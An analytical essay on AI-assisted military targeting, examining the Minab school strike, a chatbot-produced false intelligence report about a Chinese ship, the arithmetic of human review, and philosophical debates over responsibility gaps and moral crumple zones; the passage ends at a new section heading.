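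On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had done it. The next day, open-source investigators at Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two unnamed officials as saying that the military's preliminary inquiry found the United States had carried out the attack. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, records that by June the US government had publicly said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

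Reported death tolls for the Minab strike differ. Airwars counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes a figure of 157 to a UN mission, which also found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Amnesty International (2026) reports 168 dead, including more than 100 children. The Intercept gives at least 175, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Part of the disagreement may come from outlets confusing the total with the number of children, since 168 appears as both. All the sources agree that most of the dead were children.

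The school was probably on the planners' target list. Amnesty found that the strike hit the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the adjacent Guard compound, and a stray missile would explain that pattern less well.

The school's site had once belonged to the compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty show a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. In September 2026 Bloomberg published the fullest account of what happened next, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retell that account. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but both pieces say the central failure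 was that American databases still listed the school as a Guard facility.

By 2018, a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan adds that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times report that also mentions a missed note and systems that did not exchange data. In the previous section's terms, the people who approved the strike were not aware that the building was a school, although somebody in the American military had been.

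### What Maven did and what people expected of it

Reports differ on how the school got onto the list. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System recommended the site. CNN's sources, cited by Military Times, said that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both accounts could be true if the site had been in the database for years as a military facility and Maven only ranked the existing entry and passed it on.

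Maven's involvement is weak evidence that it caused the error. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it would have been involved in nearly every mistake and success. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. That is likely, but it doesn't show how much the person knew.

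Errors in databases also misled planners long before Maven. In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had put the intended target, a Yugoslav military supply office, at the wrong address, and the databases meant to catch such errors still placed the embassy at a site it had left years before. No AI chose the target. The CIA proposed no other targets during the campaign, so a long target list cannot explain why nobody caught the mistake.

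Accounts of the warnings before the Minab school strike also seem to conflict. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders ignored them for "expediency".

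These accounts point to different failures. If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, they made an error of omission. They had also misunderstood what the system was for, which is a failure of awareness about the machine. If commanders saw the alerts and went ahead, they relied on the software too little, and better calibrated trust among the staff below them would not have helped. The accounts could both be true if the alerts were in a different tool, or if they warned that many records were old without singling out the school. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry.

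Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That position is reasonable for a product that nobody had asked to check the data. But it means that the staff who expected a flag were relying on a safeguard that Palantir says was not its job to provide.

The Pentagon had meanwhile removed people who might have noticed problems with targets. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, it cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. The order for a very large assault came only in the last days of February. With Maven's help, work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes,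 and American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The organisation's rules and choices therefore failed at several points before any officer approved the strike. Over-reliance on Maven probably contributed, but the evidence for this is a report of what some staff expected. Restoring the civilian-harm team might not have saved the school, because the database record would have misled its members too unless they had looked at a recent image.

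### An inquiry that few people can learn from

Military staff normally assess a strike in three stages. In the first two, they check whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts review all the available intelligence. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post summary of a CNN report, says commanders had not ordered the third stage for the Minab school strike by early July. CNN's sources called the delay unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

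They disagreed about the reason. One said the review could not run alongside an independent investigation, which the Pentagon had assigned to a general from outside Central Command. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an assessment of earlier strikes on Iran undermined the president's claims about their success. Central Command received the general's findings in April. A defence official attributed the further delay to the need to examine mistakes going back years.

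Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Those commanders therefore lacked feedback that could have corrected their reliance on the targeting process. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. By late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

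Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

More AI could help fix the problem, because software can quickly do the tedious work of comparing thousands of records with recent images. The benefit depends on how reviewers react. Suppose people alone catch 50% of outdated records and a new tool catches 80%. If the two miss different cases at random, together they catch 90%. If people become less careful and catch only 10% of what the tool misses, the total is 82%, still much better than people alone. But if the tool catches only 40%, the same drop in care would leave the total at 46%, worse than people alone. Central Command would need to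 measure both how many outdated records the tool catches and how many of the remaining ones reviewers catch to know which case applies. It would also need to tell reviewers what the tool cannot detect, or they may expect too much of it, as some apparently did in February.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Reviewers at Minab knew that software was helping to prepare their targets, but in another case from the same war, officials apparently acted on an AI's conclusion without knowing it came from one. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in September that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, after an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

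Everything known about the incident comes from CNN's unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations. One source called the report "entirely false". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either, so there is no official confirmation or denial. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

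Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. By the time officials looked at the report more closely, aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board.

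Each step in producing the report hid more of the uncertainty behind the error. A manifest lists goods, often in vague terms, so anyone reading it can see how much is guesswork. A chatbot turns this into a fluent answer in which guesses and evidence look alike, and putting that answer in the standard format hides that it came from a chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. They trust a report like this because hundreds of similar ones have turned out to be sound.

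Combining sources can make this worse, because each step adds a chance of error. Suppose the conclusion requires three steps: reading the manifest correctly, matching it to the right intercepts, and inferring the purpose of the goods. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. If a report states only the conclusion, readers have no reason to put their confidence in it below 90%, or even to think of it as a probability.

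Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief their colleagues on uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from. That seems right, and the formatting step adds to the problem, because poorly sourced reports used to be more likely to look poorly sourced.

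Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. The analyst followed wrong advice, and the later review suggests that closer reading could expose the error. But nobody has reported how much time the analyst had or which checks they skipped, and those details are needed to tell bias from an honest mistake. The commanders' error was different, because they did not know about the chatbot and so could not judge how far to trust it. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false, knew that the warning came from a computer.

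According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. A simple rule requiring every report to state which findings came from an AI and to link to the original evidence would have kept the doubt visible, though it would not have guaranteed that anyone acted on it.

CNN's sources did not explain what prompted the late check, but the nature of the operation may have helped. Boarding a Chinese ship in wartime is rare, takes hours to prepare and could start a conflict with a nuclear power, so many people had both a reason and some time to ask how good the intelligence was. A building that is one of 1,000 targets in a day gets much less attention. But even for the ship, the check came only shortly before the boarding was due, so it looks more like luck than a reliable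 safeguard.

### The arithmetic of review

Simple multiplication gives the amount of checking that is possible. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of what any army did. They assume that one person reviews each target and everyone works a 12-hour shift without a break.

| Time per target | Work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish in one day | Work for 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
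| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 206 hours |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 7 | 3,083 hours |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 28 | 12,333 hours |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 84 | 37,000 hours |

If the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team had tried to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have had 43 seconds for each. The original team of ten, dividing the targets among them, would have had about seven minutes for each. Neither figure includes time for discussion or for requesting a newer image from another agency.

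Yet a 20-minute review of every target would occupy 28 people for a day, which is a small commitment by military standards. Armies also prepare most fixed targets before a war starts, so the review could be done before the day of the strikes. Six people could complete it in five days. Given how many people use Maven, the shortage of reviewers seems to reflect priorities more than a lack of resources.

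Such a review would also reject some valid targets. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the operator in the earlier accuracy table would stop six wrongful strikes in 1,000 and delay about 50 valid ones. This is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about eight times as bad as delaying a valid one. For a fixed building, the delay may last only until someone obtains a fresh image, whereas a strike on a school cannot be undone. The case for review is weaker for a mobile launcher, which may fire or move during the delay.

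Reviewers can divide their time unevenly. If software finds that 200 of the 1,000 records are old and haven't been verified recently, reviewers could spend an hour on each of those and ten minutes on each of the other 800, and the total would still be 333 hours. At Minab, the record had been wrong for about a decade, so rereading it would not have helped, but an hour with recent images would probably have been enough to see the football pitch.

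Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the number of approvals grows while the number of reviewers does not, each reviewer has less time per decision, which supports the warning. This also suggests that an army can avoid the problem by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets a day.

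### Restraint when every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that machine-made target lists erode restraint even when every strike is lawful, a further objection that better checking would not answer. Distinction and proportionality apply to each attack separately, and neither rule limits how many attacks an army may make. When targets took weeks to find, their scarcity informally limited the number of attacks.

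Kochavi's figures show how much that limit can change. Suppose commanders expect each strike to kill two civilians and reasonably judge this proportionate every time. The expected toll is 100 civilians in a year at 50 strikes a year, but 3,000 in a month at 50 strikes a day, although nobody has approved an attack expected to kill more than two. When hundreds of approved targets are waiting, commanders may also feel they have to justify not striking, whereas with few targets they have to justify striking.

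The same worry applies to strategy. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. More strikes do not necessarily lead to victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. Nine months after the opening strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This weakens the case for treating the number of targets as a measure of success, though it does not prove that fewer strikes would have worked better.

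Faster analysis can also free time for checking. If software prepares a file in ten minutes that used to take three hours, an army that keeps the number of targets constant gains almost three hours per target to check for schools. A longer list of possible targets can also reduce harm, because it lets a commander choose one far from any homes. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

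Both arguments are sound but limited, since software doesn't determine how an army uses the time it saves. The available evidence suggests that commanders used most of that time to strike more targets in the first weeks in Gaza and the first day in Iran. After Central Command's later changes, some of it went to checking targets. Central Command could show that this has lasted by publishing how many minutes reviewers spend on each target, how many targets they reject, and how many strikes follow each day.

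## Whether joint decisions leave nobody responsible

After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators may list everyone who contributed and still not find anyone who deserves the blame. Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines make such cases unavoidable. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should answer for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Their argument is about machines that act alone, so it may not apply when a person approves every strike.

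### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a warehouse that turns out to be a clinic. The officer, the targeting software and a faulty sensor may all be causally responsible, which means only that they contributed to the result. The officer's commander has role responsibility, which comes with the job. In Australian military doctrine, as described in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), every commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. Someone is morally responsible if others can justly blame or praise them. A person or state is legally responsible if the law makes them liable, and courts sometimes impose liability on people who did nothing morally wrong.

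Being answerable also differs from being blameworthy. Matthias (2004) notes in *The responsibility gap* that calling people responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that it is fitting to resent, censure or praise them. The officer owes the victims' families an explanation, and a good one may show that the officer was not to blame. A duty to compensate differs from both. Königs (2022) suggests in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that it might be just to make people pay for harm they caused blamelessly.

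According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually accept two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over the act and known enough about what they were doing. An officer lacks control if a fault in the console sends the order before they decide, and lacks knowledge if an enemy has planted a forged image in the file.

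Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. An officer who never opened the recent photograph attached to the file cannot plead that they didn't know about the clinic. Philosophers disagree about harder cases, and *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. On one, people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they should have found out more. On the other, they are culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. Suppose an officer has seen hundreds of correct recommendations and no longer thinks of checking. On the first view, the officer is not culpable, at least at that moment. On the second, they are culpable if they had stopped caring who was in the buildings, but not if they were exhausted.

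### The argument for a gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

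A machine that learns while it operates fits neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own camera which kinds of ground are easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it collected after landing.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

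1. People are blameworthy for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what it would do.
2. The developers of a sufficiently autonomous machine cannot control or predict its particular choices.
3. The commander who sends it into battle cannot do so either.
4. The machine cannot bear blame itself, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore, nobody is blameworthy for some of the harm it does.
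6. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
7. Therefore, using such machines in war is wrong.

Matthias reaches a conclusion like step 5 and thinks society will have to adapt because it cannot do without learning machines. Sparrow adds the last two steps. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to bear full blame. Wood objects that children under the stress of war are far less predictable than any weapon a force could lawfully use.

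### Testing the premises

Few people dispute that today's military software cannot bear blame. Steps 2 and 3 are more doubtful, because developers and commanders can know how often a machine fails without knowing when it will. Matthias considers this reply and rejects it because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out a particular error. But people are often to blame for taking risks even when they could not have known who would be harmed. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes on the advice of a system that is wrong 1% of the time can expect about ten wrongful strikes. The commander chose to accept that number and can be blamed if a reasonable precaution would have reduced it.

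Sparrow accepts a version of this for existing weapons. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible when they do. He argues that the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be blamed for decisions made by someone or something else. This reply defends his argument but limits it to machines much more independent than those now in use. When a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado in 2003, the error was closer to a badly aimed shell than to a decision to kill prisoners.

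Königs gives the example of an engineer who sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict and makes no effort to reduce the risk to bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her, nor would it excuse anyone else who was negligent, reckless or malicious. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if everyone took proper care, and Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when careful people would escape blame because of a machine's autonomy.

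A hidden flaw might leave nobody responsible. Suppose a force tests a detector in all the terrain it expects to fight in and trains its crews well, but the model has learned to associate a certain roof rack with missile launchers, and the force strikes a bus. Perhaps nobody was careless, but the same could be true of a shell with an undetectable crack, and most people would call both accidents. Sparrow allows for accidents but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. Whether a detector is such a weapon depends on how often careful users still get unforeseeable results. The excuse also weakens after the first such strike, because anyone who keeps using the detector then knows about the flaw.

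People who lack control at the moment of harm may still be to blame for it because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver cannot steer properly but chose to drink. Similarly, blame for a rushed approval can be traced to the commander who cut the time for review. The person is to blame only if they could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm at the time. An official who approved a file format ten years ago may have had no reason to expect that it would hide the age of a target record. The two conditions must therefore still be met, but at the time of the earlier choice.

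Another reply is that people can share responsibility. Two officers who jointly order a massacre are each fully to blame, so dividing a decision among many people need not leave each with too little blame. But each of them must still have done something blameworthy, so if everyone involved has a good excuse, nobody is to blame.

Step 6 may be the weakest part of Sparrow's argument. Königs points out that an attack can comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and necessity whether or not anyone is to blame if it goes wrong. Sparrow also argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility disrespects them by treating them like vermin. Königs replies that sparing a single life matters more than expressing respect, and that an army can express respect in other ways. Sparrow concedes in a later paper, *Robots and respect*, that if such weapons are only a means people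 use to kill, the argument from respect depends on convention, but he still thinks the argument is strong enough to support a ban. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about these weapons.

Sparrow is more persuasive when he writes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. But someone can owe them that answer without being to blame. Step 6 is plausible if "responsible" means answerable, while step 5 shows at most that nobody is blameworthy. The conclusion follows only if "responsible" means the same thing in both steps.

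Königs thinks that any responsibility gaps that do exist are mostly harmless. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The disagreement is partly about what "gap" means, since Königs accepts that others may define it as a problematic absence of responsibility, and writes that he would deny that gaps exist in this sense.

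A more practical worry is that joint decisions could weaken people's incentive to be careful. Königs argues that people would still have reason to be careful, since carelessness would still be blameworthy. That is true in principle, but blame deters only if someone can show who was careless. When nobody can reconstruct why a system recommended a target or who knew about its faults, careless people may escape blame as easily as if there were a real responsibility gap.

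*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. A commander could promise in advance to explain every strike and to seek compensation for victims. That promise would make the commander answerable, which is most of what step 6 can reasonably require. It would not make the commander blameworthy for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent.

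### When a person approves every strike

With decision support, a person approves each strike, so there is always a human act to examine. Sparrow thinks requiring approval would avoid the problem for a time, but that the speed of battle and the risk of losing communications will push armies to drop the requirement. He adds that a version of the problem remains even when people make the final decision. If a fighter pilot's display wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting it down.

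Matthias doubts that supervision helps when a machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. He remarks of a system for diagnosing lung cancer that nobody would need it if an expert could check every result. This remark goes too far, because checking the few items that software has flagged can take much less work than searching through everything.

Whether a person who approves a decision is responsible for it depends on what they knew and what they could do. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ideas, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", and co-decision can produce both. Poor situational awareness limits what an officer knows, so one who sees only a label and a score may have no idea that the building is a clinic. Time pressure limits what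 an officer can do by removing alternatives such as requesting another image. The table compares four officers who approve the same mistaken strike.

| What the officer can see | Ten minutes to decide | Twenty seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A recent image, one click away | Largely to blame for not looking | Less to blame, since there was time for a glance but not a proper check |
| Only a label and a score | Partly to blame for not asking for more | Could only accept or refuse without checking |

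Even the last officer could refuse. People who know they cannot check a recommendation also know they are taking a risk by approving it, so the officer's ignorance about the building is not a complete excuse. Approval was reasonable if the officer relied on superiors' assurance that someone else had verified every target, but it looks reckless if the officer knew that one target in ten was wrong and that nobody else was checking. The consequences of refusing also matter. Avoiding a bad performance report is a weak excuse for approving a strike, whereas refusing to fire at what appears to be an incoming missile may get the crew killed.

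Responsibility also depends on what causes the time pressure. For an air-defence crew it is the incoming missile, but in a targeting cell commanders usually set the pace. The officer at the keyboard then has little control over the decision, while the commanders have a great deal. The officer who gives formal approval may therefore bear little responsibility without leaving a gap, because the commanders are responsible for the pace they set.

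People can also control an act without knowing its consequences. The tactical director who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in April 2003 gave the order freely, but apparently did not realise that the system would fire. Whether the director was to blame for not knowing this depends largely on their training.

### When the wrong person takes the blame

Another worry is that the wrong person takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

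Elish's examples come from civilian life. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Cooling water was actually draining away through a valve that had stuck open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters, but newspapers blamed human error.

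In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France airliner, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though software does most of the flying. Elish argues that control has effectively been distributed, but responsibility has not been distributed to match.

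The operators in these cases did make mistakes, so someone in a moral crumple zone can deserve some of the blame and still receive far too much. The US Navy initially blamed the crew for the USS John McCain collision, which looks like a military example.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. Elish bases this on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months tracing the cause by the time the accidents became public. Elish's view is plausible, but a few well-known cases cannot show how common the pattern is.

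The Therac-25 also illustrates the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. Programmers, managers and executives all contributed to the machine. Königs notes that this problem is not unique to autonomous systems, and it can arise in any large organisation.

A series of checks by different people can become much weaker even if each person relaxes only somewhat. Suppose four people check a target record in turn, and each independently catches 70% of the outdated records that reach them. Fewer than 1% of outdated records then get through all four checks. If each person assumes that the others will be careful and catches only 30%, about 24% get through, roughly 30 times as many, and each person can point to the three other checks.

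| Problem | Who deserves blame | Who tends to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | Nobody, or someone who does not deserve it |
| Moral crumple zone | Largely people further from the event | The nearest operator |
| Many hands | Several people, for different failings | Often nobody, because their parts are hard to separate |

Good records of who decided what can help with the problem of many hands, and an investigation that extends beyond the operator can correct a moral crumple zone. Neither can identify a culprit in a true responsibility gap, because there is none.

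### One strike, five contributors

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's database lists a building as an arms depot. The depot closed four years ago, and a clinic moved in. The agency's rules require a check every two years, but the unit in charge missed the last one and left the entry marked as valid.

A company's software compares the entry with other data and displays "97% match". The score measures how well the building's shape and position fit the entry, not whether the entry is up to date. This limitation appears in the manual but not on the screen. The team that connected the database to the software removed the "last verified" date because test users wanted a simpler display. On the first day of a war, a commander orders 300 strikes and allows a minute to review each one. An operator approves the strike on the clinic after 40 seconds.

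| Contributor | What they knew or should have known | What they could have done | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The check was overdue | Mark the entry as unverified | Substantial |
| Developer | Users could misread the score | Give it a clearer label | Some |
| Integrator | Entries go out of date, and the screen hid their age | Keep the date on the screen | Substantial |
| Commander | A minute was too short to check a building | Add reviewers or order fewer strikes | Probably the most, unless the pace was militarily necessary |
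| Operator | Only the label and the score | Ask for an image or refuse | Little |

Small changes to the facts would change these judgements. If the integrators had told the commander that the date was missing and the commander had still gone ahead, the commander would bear more of the blame. If the data owner had asked for more staff and been refused, some of the data owner's blame would shift to whoever refused. And if the operator's screen had shown ambulances outside the building, the operator would bear much more blame, even with only a minute to decide.

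Suppose instead that the agency had checked the building the day before and the clinic had moved in overnight. Perhaps nobody would then be to blame. This would still not be a responsibility gap as Königs defines it, because the absence of blame would not result from a machine's autonomy.

The original case does not depend on autonomy either. The software did what its developers had built it to do, and people caused every failure. If the score had come from a model whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct, the developers would know less about why it was wrong, but they would still have chosen to supply an unexplained score for choosing targets. The case is therefore closer to the problem of many hands than to a responsibility gap. It would also become a moral crumple zone if an inquiry punished only the operator.

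### Making integrators more visible

An inquiry into the invented case could easily overlook the integrators, the people who fitted the technology into the organisation. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in *Integrators at War* that people tend to blame failures on either "design faults" or "user error", and so forget the integrators. Integrators have to understand both the developers, who may know little about war, and the users, who may know little about software.

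Müller and colleagues give the Japanese navy's use of codes in the Second World War as one historical example. A cipher can be mathematically strong and still fail because of how people use it. American codebreakers discovered the plan to attack Midway in 1942 partly because the Japanese kept using the same codeword for the island. Müller and colleagues think better integration, including training, would have led to safer habits.

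They propose ten "pillars" for integration, from planning and data handling to documentation, feedback and emergency responses. They also recommend compulsory training for integrators, organised discussions with users, and minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities. In the invented case, such standards might have required someone to approve the removal of the date and to record the reason.

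However, integrators who have responsibility without authority could become another moral crumple zone. Müller and colleagues recognise that senior users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and that people in a weak position may keep quiet about risks. The standards would therefore need to let integrators delay a system or record an objection. Integrators can also be hard to identify, since they may work for a supplier, a contractor or the armed forces.

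*Integrators at War* concerns decisions to start a war, not individual strikes. Its proposals may work better for targeting, because investigators can usually find out whether a building was a clinic, while nobody can find out what would have happened if a country had not gone to war. Integrators could use targeting errors to improve the system, provided that the force investigates them and shares the results.

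### Handlers for machines

Wood's proposal to treat AI systems somewhat like military dogs would make a specific person responsible. A dog's handler answers for its mistakes, because deciding when to take off the muzzle is part of the handler's job. An AI system's handler would likewise answer for what the system does. An officer could order the handler to use the system, but the handler would have to judge whether doing so was lawful in the circumstances and halt the strike if it was not.

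Handlers would begin working with a system while developers were still training it. They would see the data and its mistakes, and try to trick the system or make it fail. They would then deploy with it, help investigate its errors, and have a say in any retraining. They should learn to recognise when the system is likely to go wrong, but they would not need to understand every calculation, just as a dog handler does not need to understand canine neurology.

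This is better than simply naming someone to take the blame. Early involvement would help handlers meet the knowledge condition, and the authority to halt a strike would help them meet the control condition. But both would have to be real. A handler who gets 20 seconds per target, or whose career suffers after a refusal, would be responsible in name only.

Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. A single fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once. Dogs may fail from fear or excitement, but machines fail because of programming errors, bad data or enemy interference, so handlers would need to look for different warning signs. Handlers might also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood only sketches the proposal and leaves the practical details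 to further work with military professionals.

Familiarity may also be less reliable with software than with a dog. An update can change a system's behaviour overnight, so the handler's experience may be out of date without any visible sign. Handlers would need to retest the system after each significant update, and have the right to refuse to use it until they had.

The model seems best suited to a small unit with a few drones, where one person can train with a system, watch it work and stop it. It suits Maven much less well, because Maven draws on databases that most of its users don't help maintain. A handler in one targeting cell could learn which vehicles the software tends to mislabel, but would be unlikely to discover that another agency had failed to update a building's record.

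## How responsible operators feel and whom others blame

Naming a person to answer for a system, as Wood proposes, does not ensure that this person will feel responsible when using it, or that others will blame them fairly when it fails. Whether someone is responsible depends on what they knew and could control, which may differ from how responsible they feel and how much others blame them.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, so Ramos, the platoon leader, authorised fire. The platoon hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately claimed full responsibility, though many people would find little to blame in a decision that every source supported. The opposite case is an officer who approves a bad strike without checking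 it, thinks of it as the computer's choice, and hears no more about it.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own actions a "sense of agency." It is narrower than feeling responsible, because people can feel that they pressed a button without feeling answerable for the result. The simplest way to measure either feeling is to ask people to rate it. Ratings are easy to interpret, but people may give the answer that makes them look good or that they think the researchers want.

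Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the time between the two. In early experiments, people gave shorter estimates when they moved voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger. Many researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

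Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, dispute this. Their participants' estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, although both were shorter than estimates after an outside event. They attribute the effect to prediction and to how the brain combines the senses. The measure also works poorly for individuals. *Intentional binding*, a conference paper, reports effects in the wrong direction for 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality study, binding correlated with ratings only at the shortest of three delays. Binding may still reveal average differences between situations, but those differences need not reflect agency.

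### Acting on orders

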